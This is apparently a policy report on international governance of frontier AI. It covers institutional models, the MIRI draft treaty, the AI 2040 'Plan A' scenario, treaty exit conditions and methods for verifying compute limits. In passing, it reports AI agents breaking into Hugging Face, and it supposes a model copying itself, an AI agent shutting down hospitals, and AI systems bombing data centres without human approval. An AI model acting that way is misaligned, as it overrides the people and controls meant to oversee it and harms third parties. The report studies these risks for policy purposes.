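People who want a stronger international body for AI usually cite an existing body as a model. The three most common models have different functions, and each depended on conditions that AI only partly meets.

| Model | Function for AI | What the original needed | Whether AI meets the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Establish what is known | Published evidence and time to review it | Partly, because companies hold much of the evidence and it ages quickly |
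| IAEA | Inspect compliance with limits | Scarce material that inspectors can count, and consent to inspection | Partly for chips, poorly for algorithms and copied models; consent is missing |
| CERN | Do research jointly | Equipment too costly for one country and results that members could publish | Mainly for safety research |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) began work in 1988 and published its first assessment in 1990, in time for the negotiations on the climate treaty of 1992. It could draw on weather stations, satellites and a large open literature. Its last two synthesis reports appeared more than eight years apart, an acceptable gap for climate science. If an AI panel had published a report when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and kept to that schedule, its next would be due in 2031.

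Governments have tried this model once before. Canada and France planned the Global Partnership on AI as an international panel like the IPCC, but it became a set of working groups that put the OECD's principles on AI into practice. It started with 15 members in 2020, grew to 29, and combined with the OECD's AI work in 2024, as Kerry and colleagues recount. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel solve the timing problem by reporting every year, but they still depend on companies to disclose what their models can do.

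The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever have all called for a similar body for AI. Nuclear inspection works because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make and inspectors can weigh them. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. That amount stays the same from year to year, but the compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold each year on the lowest estimate Barnett cites. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell at that rate, 33 grams would be enough after five years.

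The International Atomic Energy Agency also needed the consent of the states it inspects, which nuclear powers encouraged by offering help with civilian reactors. Chatham House judges that this consent is missing for AI. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it has little reason to accept international constraints on them. China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, though this obstacle would be smaller if inspectors could check the hardware without seeing the models.

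Even with consent, the agency became effective slowly. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, and it opened in 1957. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it had declared. In 1997 governments agreed on a protocol that gave inspectors wider access, but each state could decide whether to accept it. The agency cannot force a state to comply. It can report a violation to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action against the offender.

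CERN is a poor model for cooperation among the countries that lead in frontier AI. Twelve European countries founded the laboratory in 1954 because none of them could easily afford a large particle accelerator alone. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available. Its members could accept these terms because nobody expected the results to bring military or commercial advantages. The governments of the countries leading in AI do expect such advantages, and those countries don't need to share the cost. Chatham House cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital investment in 2026, more than 300 times CERN's annual budget.

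A joint laboratory for safety research would fit better, because its members could publish most of the findings. It could also help countries without a frontier developer, which face the same cost problem as the European physicists did. But it would not change the race between the leading companies.

The most ambitious form of cooperation, in which rivals hand frontier development to a common body, resembles the failed Baruch Plan more than it resembles CERN. Under that American proposal of 1946, an international authority would have owned or controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. China would probably object on the same grounds if asked to close its frontier projects while American companies still led.

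### Whether it will take a crisis

Chatham House thinks a durable system for governing AI may emerge only after a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly more politically damaging than coordinating. It gives four reasons: the rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions, the gap in resources between companies and regulators, and the lack of agreed facts. The EU, for example, allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, about a five-hundredth of what the cloud companies planned to invest in a single year. Governments that cannot test a model themselves have to rely on its developer's account, which makes it harder for them to agree on how dangerous the model is.

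History gives this forecast some support. The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, and Chernobyl led to the convention on nuclear accidents. A smaller example came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and did modest damage. Within eleven weeks, the break-in had led to a modest agreement between Trump and Xi on an incident channel.

But governments have sometimes acted without a disaster. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, although no such weapon had ever caused an accident. The agreement was relatively easy because both had missiles that could do the same job from the ground. Early AI agreements are therefore most likely to cover measures that require the leading countries to give up little, such as warnings, and least likely to include a cap.

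A crisis may not be enough either. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and governments began negotiating a pandemic treaty in 2021. They adopted it in May 2025 without the United States and postponed the most disputed part, on sharing virus samples and the vaccines made from them. An AI disaster could have a worse result. If an American AI agent shut down Chinese hospitals, China might blame the United States and end the talks. If the disaster involved a model that could copy itself, governments might agree on a limit they could no longer enforce.

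If Washington and Beijing accepted a binding limit or inspections before any serious AI accident, that would be strong evidence against Chatham House's forecast. The forecast would gain support if summits and dialogues produced only voluntary texts for several more years, and a serious accident then led to binding rules within a year or so. Even this forecast would look too optimistic if people died in an AI accident and governments responded with another declaration.

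### Whether a network suits AI better than a central body

Kerry and colleagues prefer many overlapping bodies to one central authority. They compare this arrangement to the internet, which has no central government and can route traffic around a failure. Small groups of similar countries can act quickly, other bodies can adopt what works, and the failure of one forum does not stop the rest. A single large organisation would move more slowly and bring every geopolitical dispute into one forum.

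The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, under the Japanese presidency. The code built on promises that companies had made to the White House. Another 49 governments then backed it, and the OECD worked out how companies should report on whether they follow it. Technical standards have spread in a similar way. A joint committee of the two main international standards organisations has members from 59 countries and had published 21 AI standards by early 2025.

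Involving more bodies makes success more likely when only one of them has to succeed, but less likely when all of them must. Suppose five organisations could each pass on a warning about a dangerous model, and each independently has a 60% chance of doing so in time. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. If a limit on training works only when five groups of countries all enforce it, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

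The examples in *Network architecture for global AI policy* mostly concern cooperation that participants want anyway. Companies gain by following a common technical standard, for instance, because they can sell in more countries. But a company that accepts a cap on training gains only if its rivals accept it too, and in a network it can look for a country or forum with weaker rules. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they write that no broad consensus on military AI is possible unless the United States and China agree first.

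The network would look stronger if developers changed their models or delayed releases because of standards written by bodies that their own governments do not belong to, or if institutes in rival groups began to accept each other's test results. The case for a central body would grow if developers moved training to countries with weaker rules, or if WAICO and the Western bodies defined the same danger in incompatible ways.

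A network can also prepare for the crisis that Chatham House expects. Governments completed the convention on nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, partly because the IAEA already had a staff, a meeting place and its 1985 guidelines on reporting accidents across borders. The guidelines were voluntary and the Soviet government had not followed them, but they gave the negotiators a draft to start from.

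## Setting limits on development and conditions for lifting them

Governments that wanted to limit frontier AI would first have to choose what to limit. Nobody can yet measure danger precisely enough to write a rule that forbids only dangerous systems, so most proposals restrict something easier to measure, such as computing power, and need a way to change or end the restriction later.

### What an agreement could restrict

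| Restriction | What it stops | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Larger training runs | Useful models that need scale | Better algorithms get more from the same compute |
| Size of unmonitored chip clusters | Large runs in secret | Owners have to declare or move their chips | Developers link many small sites |
| Specified research | Better algorithms | Less freedom to study and publish | Small teams work unnoticed |
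| Share of compute spent on AI R&D | Some of the speed-up from automated research | Slower product improvement | Total compute grows, or developers relabel research |
| Specified capabilities | Particular dangers, whatever the method | Legitimate uses of the same skills | Tests miss the capability, or find it too late |
| Release of models | Misuse by customers and the spread of weights | Users wait for better models | The developer still runs the model internally |

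Training compute is a popular choice for limits because a government can estimate it before a run begins. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prefer to limit capabilities, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Compute is therefore a proxy for capability, and it becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after three years a developer can stay within the same cap and train a model that would have needed 27 times as much compute when the cap was set.

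A limit on automated AI R&D could slow research without banning any particular subject. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, suggests requiring developers to devote 80% of their compute to serving customers and at most 20% to R&D (interview summarized in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). If a developer now uses 60% for R&D, the rule would cut its research compute to a third. But if its total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, its research compute would return to the old level in about 14 months. The rule also needs a strict definition of a customer, or a developer could sell its model to a subsidiary that does the research. Anthropic's trial rule of waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in such research doesn't require counting compute, but it only delays the work.

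Limits on capabilities, such as the *red lines* that scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024, come closest to what governments worry about. Finke's further examples include the ability to do a large fraction of today's intellectual work or to carry out cyberattacks at a given level. Such a red line would not need to move as algorithms improved, because it would describe the danger directly. But the parties would need tests that developers could not cheat, and would have to agree on which capabilities are valuable enough to allow. A model that finds weaknesses in software, for example, is useful to both defenders and attackers.

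Tests can also miss a red-line capability if the model shows it only rarely. Suppose a model succeeds at copying itself in one of every 1,000 attempts. Testers who try 300 times have a 74% chance of seeing no success, and they would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the developer then runs a million copies of the model, such successes would be common. The developer has also already trained the model by the time it is tested, so the parties would need to set the line well below the capability they fear.

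Restrictions on release matter most for open-weight models, and they do little about accidents in a developer's own tests.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher, Peter Barnett and their co-authors published their draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025. They cite experts who put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and they consider this risk unacceptable. Their agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence until developers can proceed safely, which might take decades.

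The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build such a system, so that inspectors do not have to prove what a developer intended.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
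| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training for an existing model | Prohibited |

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024 and 1/500 of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. Developers could keep running their existing models but could not train new ones above the ceiling. The exceptions could cover safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The separate limit on further training exists because many large models already have public weights. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling in mid-2025. Governments cannot stop people from using models whose weights are already public, but they could stop major modifications.

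Anyone who owns a cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. The owners could keep their property. Large data centres could stay where they were, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely.

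The figure of 16 comes from the training limits. An H100 nominally does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that developers often use for training. At 50% utilisation, 16 of them do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, an unmonitored cluster would take about 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where the monitored range begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the prohibited range begins.

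The coalition would aim to include every country, but the United States and China would run it. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that makes decisions by consensus, so either could block a change. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work. The director-general could tighten the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. For Taiwan, Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

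Before any run in the monitored range, the developer would have to show the technical body its code and training data under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. A French or Indian company would need permission from two foreign governments to train a model far weaker than those American companies already sell. The complaint that two powers would be deciding for everyone is strongest here.

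The research ban would cover work that advances general AI towards superintelligence, and work that would make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but give three reasons for doing it here. First, ordinary algorithmic progress would steadily lower the compute that a dangerous model needs. At threefold progress a year, the permitted 16 chips would do the work of more than 400 after three years, and the limit would have to fall below one chip to offset that. Second, a discovery could lower the compute needed suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Third, researchers might find an approach that does not need large numbers of chips. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such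 research, which makes a ban more practical, though automated researchers would weaken this advantage.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several costs and weaknesses:

- The world would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, and industry and financial markets would lose money.
- The United States would give up its lead.
- Inspections could leak secrets, and governments could misuse the monitoring to control their citizens.
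- A state that broke the agreement openly could move quickly, because the chips would still exist.
- Models that improve by calculating for longer when they answer make a cap on training less effective.

In reply to the worry about authoritarian control, they argue that a private race to superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever built. This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it will not persuade someone who thinks superintelligence is distant or impossible, because that person sees the surveillance as a harm with no matching benefit.

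The argument about forgone benefits depends on similar beliefs. Suppose better AI would add one percentage point to annual economic growth. After a 20-year halt, incomes would be about 18% lower than without it. Most people would accept that loss to remove a 10% chance of extinction, but fewer would accept it to remove a chance of one in 10,000. Scher and colleagues argue that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk but might be too short to learn how to control superintelligence. They also doubt that AI systems could safely do this research, since the early ones might be untrustworthy.

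Scher and colleagues thought the draft would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but they expect that governments would need more invasive controls if they waited until a dangerous model existed, a point Barnett develops in *The Closing Window*. They recognise that neither the United States nor China is ready to sign, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

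### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes Plan A, which would require developers to publish better methods, whereas the MIRI draft would stop people from developing them. *AI 2040* recommends the plan through a story about the next 14 years, which is not meant as a forecast. The group chose this format because it thinks many policies look less convincing once someone describes in detail how they would succeed.

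Kokotajlo gives the plan four principles:

1. *Buy time.* Governments prevent an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve their successors ever faster, so that progress continues at a more normal speed.
2. *Total research transparency.* Developers publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, while customers' conversations stay private.
3. *Spread AI widely.* Companies in several countries catch up with the frontier, so that no small group controls the only powerful systems.
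4. *Make progress reversible.* If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the data centres built after it began, so that a new race starts with roughly the old amount of compute.

The main dates in the scenario are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make the deal |
| 2030 | Superintelligence would have arrived without it |
| 2032–33 | The economy grows by about 85% |
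| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at AI that outperforms top human experts |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans have paid jobs |
| 2040 | Developers build superintelligence |

The commentary *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)* describes a plan with two pauses. In the first, countries declare their computing infrastructure and halt all new training while they negotiate. Training then resumes under the transparency rules. The second pause comes in the mid-2030s, when the permitted systems are already better than human experts. It gives people time to use those systems for research on *alignment*, the problem of making an AI's goals match its developers' intentions, and can continue indefinitely if that research fails.

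Daily life would still change quickly. Governments would issue tradable compute permits to keep the economy from more than doubling each year. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." Governments would also pay citizens a dividend because so few would have jobs.

Kokotajlo's team puts the probability that Plan A or something like it happens at 5 to 20%. He also sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these imply a 4 to 17% chance that the plan is adopted and avoids catastrophe. He defends the plan as less bad than the alternatives, and overall he expects that people will not solve the alignment problem in time.

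### Whether Plan A could be reversed

The fourth principle depends on what the AI Futures Project calls *mutually assured compute destruction*. Each power would put its data centres where its rival could destroy them. As Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes it, American data centres would go to Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones to Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep working. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it could stop the messages and bomb the data centres.

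This matters because Plan A restricts improvements in software while compute keeps growing. Forethought calculates from the plan's own figures that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If compute has grown by a factor C, the speed-up is therefore

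s = 5^(log₁₀ C)

This makes an explosion 25 times faster after a hundredfold increase and 625 times faster after a ten-thousandfold one. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Developers would also have a published stock of powerful algorithms that the deal forbade them to use, and a cheat could start using all of them at once.

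Detecting and destroying a secret project within hours would be difficult, but Forethought worries most about whether a government would choose to do it. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy the Chinese ones in return. China would suffer an enormous economic loss, and the Americans might already have copied their new model elsewhere. China could instead join the race and keep its data centres. Fear of retaliation discourages a first attack in nuclear deterrence, but here the first attack is the punishment for cheating, so the same fear would discourage governments from enforcing the deal.

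Forethought suggests making the threat credible by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make a false alarm catastrophic and contradict the principle that humans should always be involved in military decisions, which Bessent says Trump and Xi have accepted.

Forethought's main alternative is to freeze the supply of computing hardware first and let software improve slowly. Governments could add data centres later if the freeze went badly, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable ones they had already allowed. The drawback is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Larger models that reason in readable text may also be easier to supervise than small ones that reason in ways people cannot read. Forethought is unsure which path is safer but prefers freezing hardware first because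 it keeps the other path open. This seems the better argument as long as nobody has shown that mutual destruction would work.

When the AI Futures Project announced the scenario, a commenter who had worked on it suggested a similar "Plan A*". Under this plan, heavy restrictions on compute would slow algorithmic progress and might gain 15 to 30 years on their own. The scenario also includes a "Plan S", a much longer halt, which one of its writers said "might even be better than Plan A".

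Another commenter objected that publishing research could spread an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on ordinary hardware. The commenter wanted to restrict advanced research to people with security clearances, under joint American and Chinese supervision. Someone replied that if both governments secretly knew such an algorithm, each could run it without telling the other. Keeping a discovery secret limits how many people can misuse it but makes it harder for two rivals to trust each other. The MIRI draft avoids choosing between publication and secrecy by trying to prevent the discovery.

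Plan A leaves more of the politics unresolved than the MIRI draft does. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for having no real decision procedures, although somebody has to decide which algorithms are too dangerous to use. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, specifies who votes and what happens if the members disagree. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries, and that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would bargain over their own interests. A country that agreed to host another power's data centres as targets would want a great deal in return.

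American politicians would have another reason to refuse the deal, which is that their country's share of the world's compute would shrink. According to Forethought, it would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. Destroying the new data centres would restore the old ratio, but China would keep the published algorithms and would probably have better chip technology than before.

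Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, criticizes the scenario from a pro-growth position and finds its economics implausible. If the economy grew much more slowly than the scenario assumes, governments would have less money for a citizens' dividend, but they might also accumulate less of the compute that makes a collapse so dangerous. His objection therefore weakens the description of life under Plan A more than the argument for limiting automated research.

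### Preparing without imposing a limit

Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a much smaller programme in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the Institute for Progress. They are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, so they recommend steps that would still be worthwhile if automated AI R&D turned out to be harmless. The recommendations cover seven areas: transparency, government expertise, risk management, verification technology, society's resilience, competition with China, and diplomacy.

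Each measure has to meet five tests. It should target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and it should not slow the use of existing AI. It should have only minor drawbacks or bring clear benefits even if the feared harm never occurs. It should not put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, and it should not create a regulator that others could easily misuse.

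If pacing became necessary, Fist and colleagues would first define the level of automation at which severe risks become likely. Once a developer crossed it, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. This would cost far less than a worldwide ceiling on training, but officials would have to recognise the threshold in time, and incentives might be too weak in a close race. The programme would also extend the American lead over China, partly to gain bargaining power, which gives China a reason to distrust the programme's diplomacy.

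The two approaches can be combined. A government that knew where its chips were and what its developers were automating would find the MIRI draft or Plan A easier to adopt later. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to adopt matching rules, partly because Chinese developers build on American progress.

### How earlier treaties ended

A government deciding whether to agree to a limit will want to know how it can get out. Finke calls a condition for loosening the restrictions a *relaxation condition* and one for ending the whole agreement a *termination condition*. Raising a compute cap in steps would be an example of relaxation. If the parties to the MIRI draft tripled their cap each year, the cap would reach the amount of compute used to train Grok 4 in just under six years.

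Finke surveyed eight international arrangements. The table adds a few dates and notice periods from the treaties themselves.

| Agreement | Planned duration | Notice for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years | 2 years | Japan gave notice, and it ended in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later unlimited | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal twice |
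| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody left, but Moscow admitted a violation |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Ozone convention and Montreal Protocol, 1985–87 | No end date | 1 year, after 4 years | Nobody left |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, renewable | 6 months | Later treaties replaced it, and the last has expired |
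| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | 1 year, after 3 years | The United States left twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 1 year, longer in wartime | Nobody left, but no nuclear power had joined |

Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its text says three.

None of these agreements sets conditions for lifting its restrictions once it has succeeded. They mostly specify what a country must do to leave early. Omitting such conditions makes sense for nuclear weapons, which do not become safe with further research. Supporters of a limit on AI usually expect that research could make development safe, so they need a clause for lifting the limit if that happens, and such clauses have hardly any precedent.

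Exit clauses have also done little to constrain countries in practice. Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in New START, the last successor to START, before the treaty expired. In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before its withdrawal would have taken effect. In 2003 it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. An AI agreement could prevent this by requiring any country that suspends its notice to restart the notice period.

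An agreement could also have no exit clause. Under the general law of treaties, a country could then leave only with everyone's consent, unless the parties had meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implied a right to it. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify leaving. Finke thinks a likely example would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance to develop more advanced AI than the members.

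### Choosing conditions for lifting a limit

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. *Accuracy* means the condition is met only when the danger has fallen, even if companies try to manipulate the condition. *Verifiability* means everyone can tell whether it has been met. *Preservation of sovereignty* means each government keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind, and *precedent* means earlier agreements have used something similar successfully.

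| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| None | Medium | Low | High | Low to medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
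| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These grades are Finke's own judgements. He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, because he assumes governments would take AI as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s. A government that worried less about AI would probably care more about keeping its freedom to leave.

A fixed end date is easy to check, but developers who expected the limit to end then could stockpile chips and prepare large training runs for the following day. An absence of incidents is weak evidence that lifting the limit would be safe, because the permitted systems would be less capable than those the limit prevented. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents deliberately. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors.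 A global project would replace the race between companies, but if lifting the limit required a particular country to join, that country could keep the limit in force by staying out.

Progress in *preparedness*, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope, is the most accurate condition for lifting a limit because it concerns the danger itself. The parties could ask a council of experts whether the limit still substantially reduces the chance of a catastrophe over the next 25 years. But governments might weigh unemployment against loss of control differently from the council, so they could ask it narrower questions, such as whether researchers can fully explain a model's outputs or prove mathematically that the model will not do certain things.

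A narrow technical test can also mislead. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers in ten test cases, and none succeeded in all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If a treaty had used the first result as its condition, the parties would have lifted the limit even though the public could break the safeguards within days. A better condition would require the safeguards to survive a long public trial and would let the parties restore the limit if someone later broke the safeguards.

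Scher and colleagues suggest requiring all of the following together: a record of solving alignment problems over several years, expert agreement that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments might add progress on unemployment and the concentration of power. This list covers more dangers than any single test, but the parties could disagree about each condition they add.

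Finke's own recommendation is to apply the restrictions immediately, for five years, and leave the hardest question, the conditions for relaxing them, until later. During those five years, a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke borrows this two-stage design from the ozone convention but puts the limits first, because AI develops much faster.

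The rules for extending or lifting a limit determine who benefits from a deadlock. If an agreement expires unless every party extends it, the government most eager to resume development can end it by refusing. The MIRI draft would instead require both the United States and China to approve a higher threshold, so either could keep the limit in place after the danger had passed. Finke suggests that if unanimity looks unlikely, a chosen group of parties could decide, but the United States and China would probably both insist on belonging to it.

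### How much notice a departing country should give

Finke recommends letting a country withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. If an outsider suddenly obtained enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit, it would need at least about four months to build a data centre for them. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free to train larger models by the time the outsider could start. About 28% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods.

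This reasoning fits a threat from outside better than one from a member. An outsider without a data centre has to build one before it can start a forbidden run, but a departing member may already have the chips, buildings and staff to start one on the day its notice expires. The other members would want a longer warning of a departure so they could negotiate or prepare. An agreement could require four months' notice when the members confirm that an outsider is close to the limit, and a year's notice otherwise.

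The four-month notice period also depends on how quickly an outsider could build a data centre. An outsider that already had an empty one with enough power could install the chips sooner, and the notice period would then be too long. If the members could reliably detect or prevent such a build-up, they could leave sooner or would not need to leave at all. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

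## Checking that the limits are kept

A government gains little from a limit on AI development if it cannot tell whether its rival is complying. Inspectors under missile treaties could mostly count large objects. Inspectors of AI would also have to find out how chips are being used, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one week and to train a forbidden model the next.

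A full system of checks would have five stages:

| Stage | Main methods | What they can show | What inspectors also learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and sites | Registers, counts on site | Where the known chips are | The size and location of a country's computing | Available now |
| Confirm the declaration is complete | Factory and sales records, location checks | Whether chips are missing | Who buys from whom | Records now; remote location checks are new |
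| Check what declared chips do | Power and network measurement, re-running samples | Whether the work matches the declaration | Code, data and methods, unless encryption hides them | Mostly needs development |
| Search for undeclared sites | Satellites, power records, intelligence, whistleblowers | Whether large hidden sites exist | Unrelated industrial and military activity | Available for large sites |
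| Watch restricted research | Interviews, auditors, code review | Whether people or AI systems work on forbidden methods | Research plans and private communications | Partly available |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such a system. Most of the proposed measures concern chips that inspectors already know about. The search for hidden sites gets less attention, although Koopmanschap and Barten think it is the stage most likely to fail.

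### Finding out where the chips are

Each country would begin by declaring its AI chips, their owners and the buildings that house them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say inspectors could immediately check these declarations by visiting the data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. This requires no new technology, but it takes a lot of staff. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also points out that visits cannot provide continuous monitoring.

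Inspectors at declared sites will not see chips that a country did not declare, but they can estimate the number of undeclared chips by comparing declarations with production records. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, because few companies make the chips and several small sites can act together as one large one. Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking new chips from the factory to a registered data centre technically sufficient today. In the worst case, governments could stop production at any factory they could not monitor.

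Chips sold before the agreement are harder to find. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A million chips would be about 17 times as many as a 100-day training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs, if each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, as an H100 can at low precision.

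Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch has identified the buildings for only 15% of the world's frontier chips. The share in large data centres is probably much higher, because Epoch counted only sites it could confirm from public sources.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would track 98.5% of chips, according to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). With today's stock, the untracked 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips, enough for about five such training runs at once. These chips would pose little danger if they were scattered among thousands of owners, so inspectors would need to know whether anyone was gathering them as well as how many there were.

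Chips can also be moved after inspectors have counted them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares ways of checking their location. Visits are well established but invasive, and video tours are somewhat less invasive. A newer, non-invasive method measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a server at a known place. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of the server. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because another device could then answer in its place.

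### Checking what declared chips are doing

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) studied rules for projects that use thousands of chips for months. They describe six sources of evidence that could be checked against one another: security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure power use and similar signals, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

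Inspectors can check a training run by repeating part of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the code and data it used, and gives inspectors a short cryptographic fingerprint of each copy. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model, but it would not match if the developer later substituted a different copy. Inspectors then choose intervals at random and repeat the calculations on computers that both sides trust. If the developer falsified 5% of the intervals, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one falsified interval. If it falsified only 1%, inspectors need a sample of about 300 for the same chance.

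Repeating calculations can confirm only the work that a developer has recorded. To find unrecorded work, inspectors have to compare the recorded total with what the chips could have done, using power meters or network records. This accounting has to be much more accurate for a low cap on training than for a high one. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors can account for 98% of that time. The other 144,000 chip-hours, at 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would allow about 5 × 10²³ FLOP of training. Two months of such gaps would exceed the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues proposed in the MIRI draft, but would reach only 0.2% of a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

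Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could recognise forbidden training from power use alone if a capable state were trying to mislead them. They think restricting the connections between chips is more promising. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips answering a customer's question only need to receive and send a little text. For example, groups of 128 chips could have fast connections within the group and very slow ones to everything else. They could still serve customers, but they could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. To check the connections, inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the code.

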